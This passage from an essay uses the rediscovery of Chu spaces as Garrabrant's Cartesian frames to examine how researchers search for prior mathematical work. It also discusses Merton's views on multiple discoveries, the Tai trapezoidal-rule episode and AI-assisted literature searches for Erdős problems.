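Garrabrant's explanation for the change is philosophical and does not mention Chu spaces. It also continues an idea from a footnote in the first post, that a rough description of a computation might in some sense come earlier than its exact details. Factored sets make this precise. Any factors that determine the detailed description also determine the rough one, so the rough one cannot come later.

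The identity with Chu spaces meant that much of the algebra was decades old, which could have discouraged Garrabrant, though he is not known to have said so. He did move away from the language of that literature. When Filan asked why factored sets were not category theory, Garrabrant replied that they could be, and that he had worked out much of that version. But he trusted his taste in category theory less, and kept changing the definitions instead of finishing the work. He also wanted readers to need as little background as possible. Another reason for the combinatorial version was that the sequence counting the factorizations of an n-element set was missing from the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences, which gave him an objective sign that the idea was new.

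Garrabrant wanted to explain why a set of possibilities should divide into two independent parts. A closer study of Chu spaces would probably not have answered this, because their definition begins with a function on A × X, just as the definition of a frame begins with one on A × E. Barr's "rational reconstruction" comes closest to a derivation. It starts with bare pairs of sets and recovers the function as the action of a monoid. That explains where the function comes from algebraically, but it doesn't explain the division, because Barr's pairs already keep the two sets separate.

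## What does the case show about searching for prior work?

Someone who has just invented Cartesian frames and searches for "agent", "environment" and "possible world" will find a lot about robots and machine learning, and will probably never see the name "Chu". Chu is a surname, so it doesn't describe the structure, and specialists call the two sides of the matrix "points" and "states". "Game" is a somewhat better keyword, because Vannucci put games and Chu spaces together in his paper titles, but it also brings up the rest of game theory.

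Differences in vocabulary can hide prior work even within a single subject. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of researchers' reports on trying OpenAI's model, includes an example from the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. Problem 515 on an online list of Paul Erdős's questions asks whether certain integrals of an entire function, a function differentiable at every complex number, stay finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper answers the question without mentioning it or Erdős. Its theorem is about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around the circle. The logarithm of the size of an entire function is subharmonic, so the theorem covers the problem, but a search for the words in the question would probably have missed it.

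Researchers can miss prior work even when it uses the same terms as their own. On the Category Theory Zulip chat server, someone asked John Baez about a 2007 paper by José Luiz Fiadeiro and Vincent Schmitt. It contained much the same theory as his later work with Kenny Courser, also under the name "structured cospans". Baez replied that somebody had already told him about the paper, but he had assumed it was about some vaguely related idea and had forgotten to read it.

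### A search that succeeds

We can remove the vocabulary by calling the two sets X and Y, the set of worlds K, and the function r. This leaves a function r : X × Y → K, which is still useless as a search query because it also describes a table of distances between cities or a list of exam marks by pupil and subject.

The morphisms make the description much more specific. In these letters, the maps f and g run in opposite directions between r and a second function s, and satisfy

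s(f(x), y′) = r(x, g(y′)).

Readers who know linear algebra have seen this pattern. If T is a linear map and T* is its adjoint, then ⟨Tv, w⟩ = ⟨v, T*w⟩, where the brackets stand for the inner product. "Adjoint" is therefore a keyword worth trying, although it has nothing to do with agents.

Next, we list the properties we have already found and see which known categories each one rules out.

| Property | Categories it rules out |
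|---|---|
| Swapping the two sides reverses every arrow | sets with functions; topological spaces with continuous functions |
| The sum and the product are different | finite-dimensional vector spaces; finite abelian groups |
| The two values must be equal, where an implication would be weaker | the category of de Paiva and Vojtáš |

The difference between sum and product is especially useful. In all three self-dual categories that Barr started from, the sum of two objects is the same as their product, but for frames the two can differ, as the one-column rain and sun frames showed. The slides for Garrabrant's first talk cover morphisms, self-duality, sums and products, so they already contain most of this list.

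Categories with a tensor product, an internal hom and a suitable duality are called star-autonomous, and anyone who looks up examples of them will soon come across the Chu construction.

A specialist can shorten the search. In another thread on the Category Theory Zulip, Brian Pinsky described a category he had come across in set theory and thought "too nice not to be a special case" of something. He did not know what to google, so he listed its basic features: two sets and a relation, pairs of maps in opposite directions, and a duality. Others soon suggested the Chu construction, and one added that the Dialectica construction was close to it.

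The first suggestion was wrong. Mike Shulman, a category theorist, noticed that Pinsky's duality also exchanged true and false, as the Dialectica one does. He asked whether "whenever" in Pinsky's source meant "if" or "if and only if". Pinsky checked and found that he had misread the source, which required only "if". His category was therefore the one Blass described in 1995. The same check gives the opposite result for frames, because a morphism requires the two worlds to be equal.

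Searching without the interpretation also misses some prior work. The search above leads to Chu spaces but not to effectivity functions, the closest precedent for ensurable sets. One can find those by keeping the interpretation and searching for "outcomes that a coalition can force". Garrabrant and his coauthors seem to have completed only the first search.

### Search first, or derive first?

A researcher who searches early can use theorems that others have already proved. Garrabrant used only some of them. He seems to have missed van Benthem's results on morphisms and the work on crosswords that settles his question about how hard morphisms are to find. Each new question also needs its own search. The crossword research doesn't mention Chu spaces, so knowing that name for frames would not have led him to it.

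An older field can supply questions as well as answers. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes a theorem that he and four colleagues proved about closed, bounded, convex sets of points with non-negative coordinates. Each such set contains a limited number of representatives such that every point in the set is at most 32 times some representative in every coordinate. They proved it for a problem in statistics and did not know where else it might apply. Given the theorem and its context, GPT-5 pointed to work from 2000 on optimisation with several competing goals, where researchers look for similar representatives but want a factor close to 1. Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues then extended their theorem to such factors.

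This episode offers little evidence that using proofs others have already checked also reduces errors, though it should. Readers of *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* found typos in its proofs, such as a tensor sign where the argument needed a sum, and Garrabrant corrected them. The more serious mistake, which Kumar refuted, was a claim about what a sum of two frames controls. Control was not a standard notion for Chu spaces, so a better search of that literature would probably not have prevented the mistake.

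An author who builds openly on older work might also gain readers who already know the material. A few forum readers knew enough category theory to improve on what Garrabrant had written, but specialists in Chu spaces do not seem to have taken up Cartesian frames.

On the other hand, people may understand a structure better if they work it out themselves. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, writing in the same collection, wonders whether he should try harder before asking a language model for help. He compares it to using a calculator, which people do much better if they can do the sum by hand. He is most comfortable asking for something he could almost certainly manage alone, given time. Garrabrant's long, elementary proofs would fit this way of working, but they don't show whether he derived the results before looking them up.

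Deriving a known result can also produce a new proof. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and after several wrong attempts it proved half of the answer. They proved the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon had published the complete result nearly three years earlier. Their half of the proof differed from Alon's, but GPT-5's half was the same as his, and GPT-5 had not cited him. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro for information about the question, it cited Alon's paper. Anyone who derives a result with such a model should ask separately whether the result has already been published.

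The case gives better reasons to search early, and to search again as new questions come up, than to derive first. A more serious reason to derive first is that the older field may have settled on its own questions. Most work on Chu spaces uses two letters, which makes observation almost trivial, so someone who learned the subject from that work might never have asked what an agent can observe. But an interest in agents is enough to raise the question, and an author can have that interest and also know the literature. Abramsky knew Chu spaces well when he applied them to physics, and he still found a new question to ask, namely how many letters a quantum system needs.

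### What the new name costs

Garrabrant chose a new name to mark his interpretation in terms of agency, which he said "also highlights different mathematical questions". *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* opens with the same distinction, that mathematicians study the object as a Chu space but without the philosophical interpretation.

A footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains "frame" partly by an analogy with linear algebra, where a frame generalises a basis by allowing redundant vectors. Similarly, several pairs of options in a Cartesian frame may lead to the same world. Garrabrant added that his frames are not frames in the linear-algebra sense. The opens of Vickers's topological systems, which are close to Chu spaces, also form a "frame" in a third sense, so someone who searches for "frame" together with "Chu space" may well end up in topology. "Controllable" and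 "observable" are also hard to search for, because engineers have long used both words in control theory.

The new name makes related work harder to find, mainly for people who start from the older name. A logician looking for computer-checked theorems about Chu spaces, for example, would need to know to search for Cartesian frames to find Kumar's. The new name also adds to an already long list of names for the same structure.

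Garrabrant's first two posts point readers who start from agents to the older literature, which immediately fixed most of this problem for them. Readers who start from Chu spaces have far fewer leads to his work. A specialist who checks what has cited Barr's monograph could find the 2021 paper, but its title, *Cartesian Frames*, doesn't mention Chu spaces. Vannucci's title, *Game Formats as Chu Spaces*, is better because people searching for either subject can find it. Garrabrant could have kept his new name and mentioned Chu spaces in a subtitle.

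### Merton on duplicate discoveries

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, disputed the common view that duplicate discoveries are wasted effort. Two other sociologists had listed about 150 such discoveries in 1922, and Merton remarked that people had repeatedly rediscovered even the idea that duplicates are important. He argued that when several scientists solve the same problem, we usually don't know how many others tried and failed. If funders paid only one person to work on each problem, some discoveries might not happen at all.

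Merton also pointed out that publishing a discovery does not ensure that anyone notices. A rediscovery puts the result in front of readers again, and more of them may notice it this time. He accepted that duplication can be wasteful when the problem is routine.

This describes the history of Chu spaces fairly well. After 1979 even Barr more or less forgot the construction, and later authors brought it to people who were unlikely to read a monograph on star-autonomous categories. Garrabrant did the same for readers interested in AI alignment. Proving again that the tensor is associative is closer to the routine work Merton had in mind, although a proof written for newcomers can still help them.

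In 1961, Merton proposed a stronger hypothesis, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work). If he was right, a discovery made only once is what needs explaining, and anyone with a simple new definition should expect to find it already in print. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because "in principle" also covers discoveries that nobody has yet made twice.

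### Tai and the trapezoidal rule

In 1994, Mary Tai published a method in the journal *Diabetes Care* for calculating the area under a glucose curve. Doctors give a patient a sugary drink, measure the glucose in the blood at intervals, and use the area under the curve to summarise the response. The method joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting trapezoids. Suppose the readings are 5, 9, 7 and 5 units after 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The area is then

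30 × (5 + 9)/2 + 30 × (9 + 7)/2 + 60 × (7 + 5)/2 = 210 + 240 + 360 = 810.

This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus, but Tai did not mention it. In October 1994, the journal printed a letter by Jane Monaco and Randy Anderson titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule", followed by a reply from Tai. Wikipedia lists both, along with a popular book's chapter on the episode, "1994, The Year Calculus was Born".

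The method Tai rediscovered was much easier to find than Chu spaces, since calculus textbooks use the phrase "area under a curve." Tai's readers also had to learn of the earlier work from other people. Garrabrant told his readers about Chu spaces himself, and a rediscovery does much less harm when its author points out the earlier work.

Merton's point about lost signals applies here too. The rule was centuries old, but Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research* that several recent articles suggested many investigators were unclear about such areas. One issue they discussed was whether to subtract the starting value. In the example above, this means subtracting 5 × 120 = 600, which leaves 210. A second patient whose glucose stays at 7 throughout has a larger total area, 840, but the subtraction leaves nothing.

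### Searching by meaning

Searching for known mathematics has become much easier since 2020. Thomas Bloom started the list of Erdős problems in 2023 because, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. In autumn 2025, Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem still listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten of them. An OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved ten unsolved problems, and Bloom objected that it had only "found references", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported. Scientific American later wrote that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 of the problems to solved, mostly by searching the literature, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 77 problems with a recorded AI-assisted search for earlier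 work. There are now also search engines for individual theorems. For *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each theorem briefly in plain English, and compared queries with those descriptions. Mathematicians wrote 111 queries from memory, and the right theorem was among the first twenty results for 45% of them, compared with 27% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 20% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search, both since replaced by newer models. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar engine, intended partly for checking whether a result already exists. Such tools can find theorems worded differently from the query, but a query about agents may still return mainly theorems about agents, so it is still worth removing the interpretation from the query and describing only the mathematical structure.

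A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Sawhney and Sellke call a published record of a failed search a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. After an AI system solved Erdős problem 728, a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that one could still exist. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open by Bloom. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but after searching further and consulting outside experts they were left with five. They found looking for earlier solutions harder than checking the proofs. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, though its authors seem not to have realised they were answering Erdős. *OpenFrontiers* (2026),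 a collection of open problems, also had to drop a problem whose answer was already in the literature.

Garrabrant and his coauthors describe their treatment of subagents as new, and there is no known record of anyone searching for an earlier version. An earlier version of their definition would be easy to miss, since an algebraist could have stated the same condition on morphisms in a lemma without mentioning agents.

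### The limits of one case

Frames are unusually easy to identify because their definition is short and the Chu construction already had an established name. A more complicated theory might match an older one only in part, or only after a long translation, and the search described above might fail.

We also know about this case because Garrabrant recognised the identity and announced it. If another author had rediscovered Chu spaces without noticing, the work would be much harder to find, so we can learn little from the known cases about how often such searches succeed. Counts of withdrawn papers have the same weakness. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, in which 2.5% of the authors withdrew their work because the results were already in print, but that figure leaves out everyone who never found the earlier work.

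Most of the evidence comes from Garrabrant's own posts. Merton found that people can be unreliable about priority, even in private. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, but also printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a colleague's work by five or six years. Nothing suggests that Garrabrant misreported the history. But he did not say when he learned of Chu spaces, so we can't count Cartesian frames as a success either for searching first or for deriving first. We also can't tell whether the new name put specialists off, because he stopped developing the theory soon after he published it, and that alone could explain why they took so little notice.
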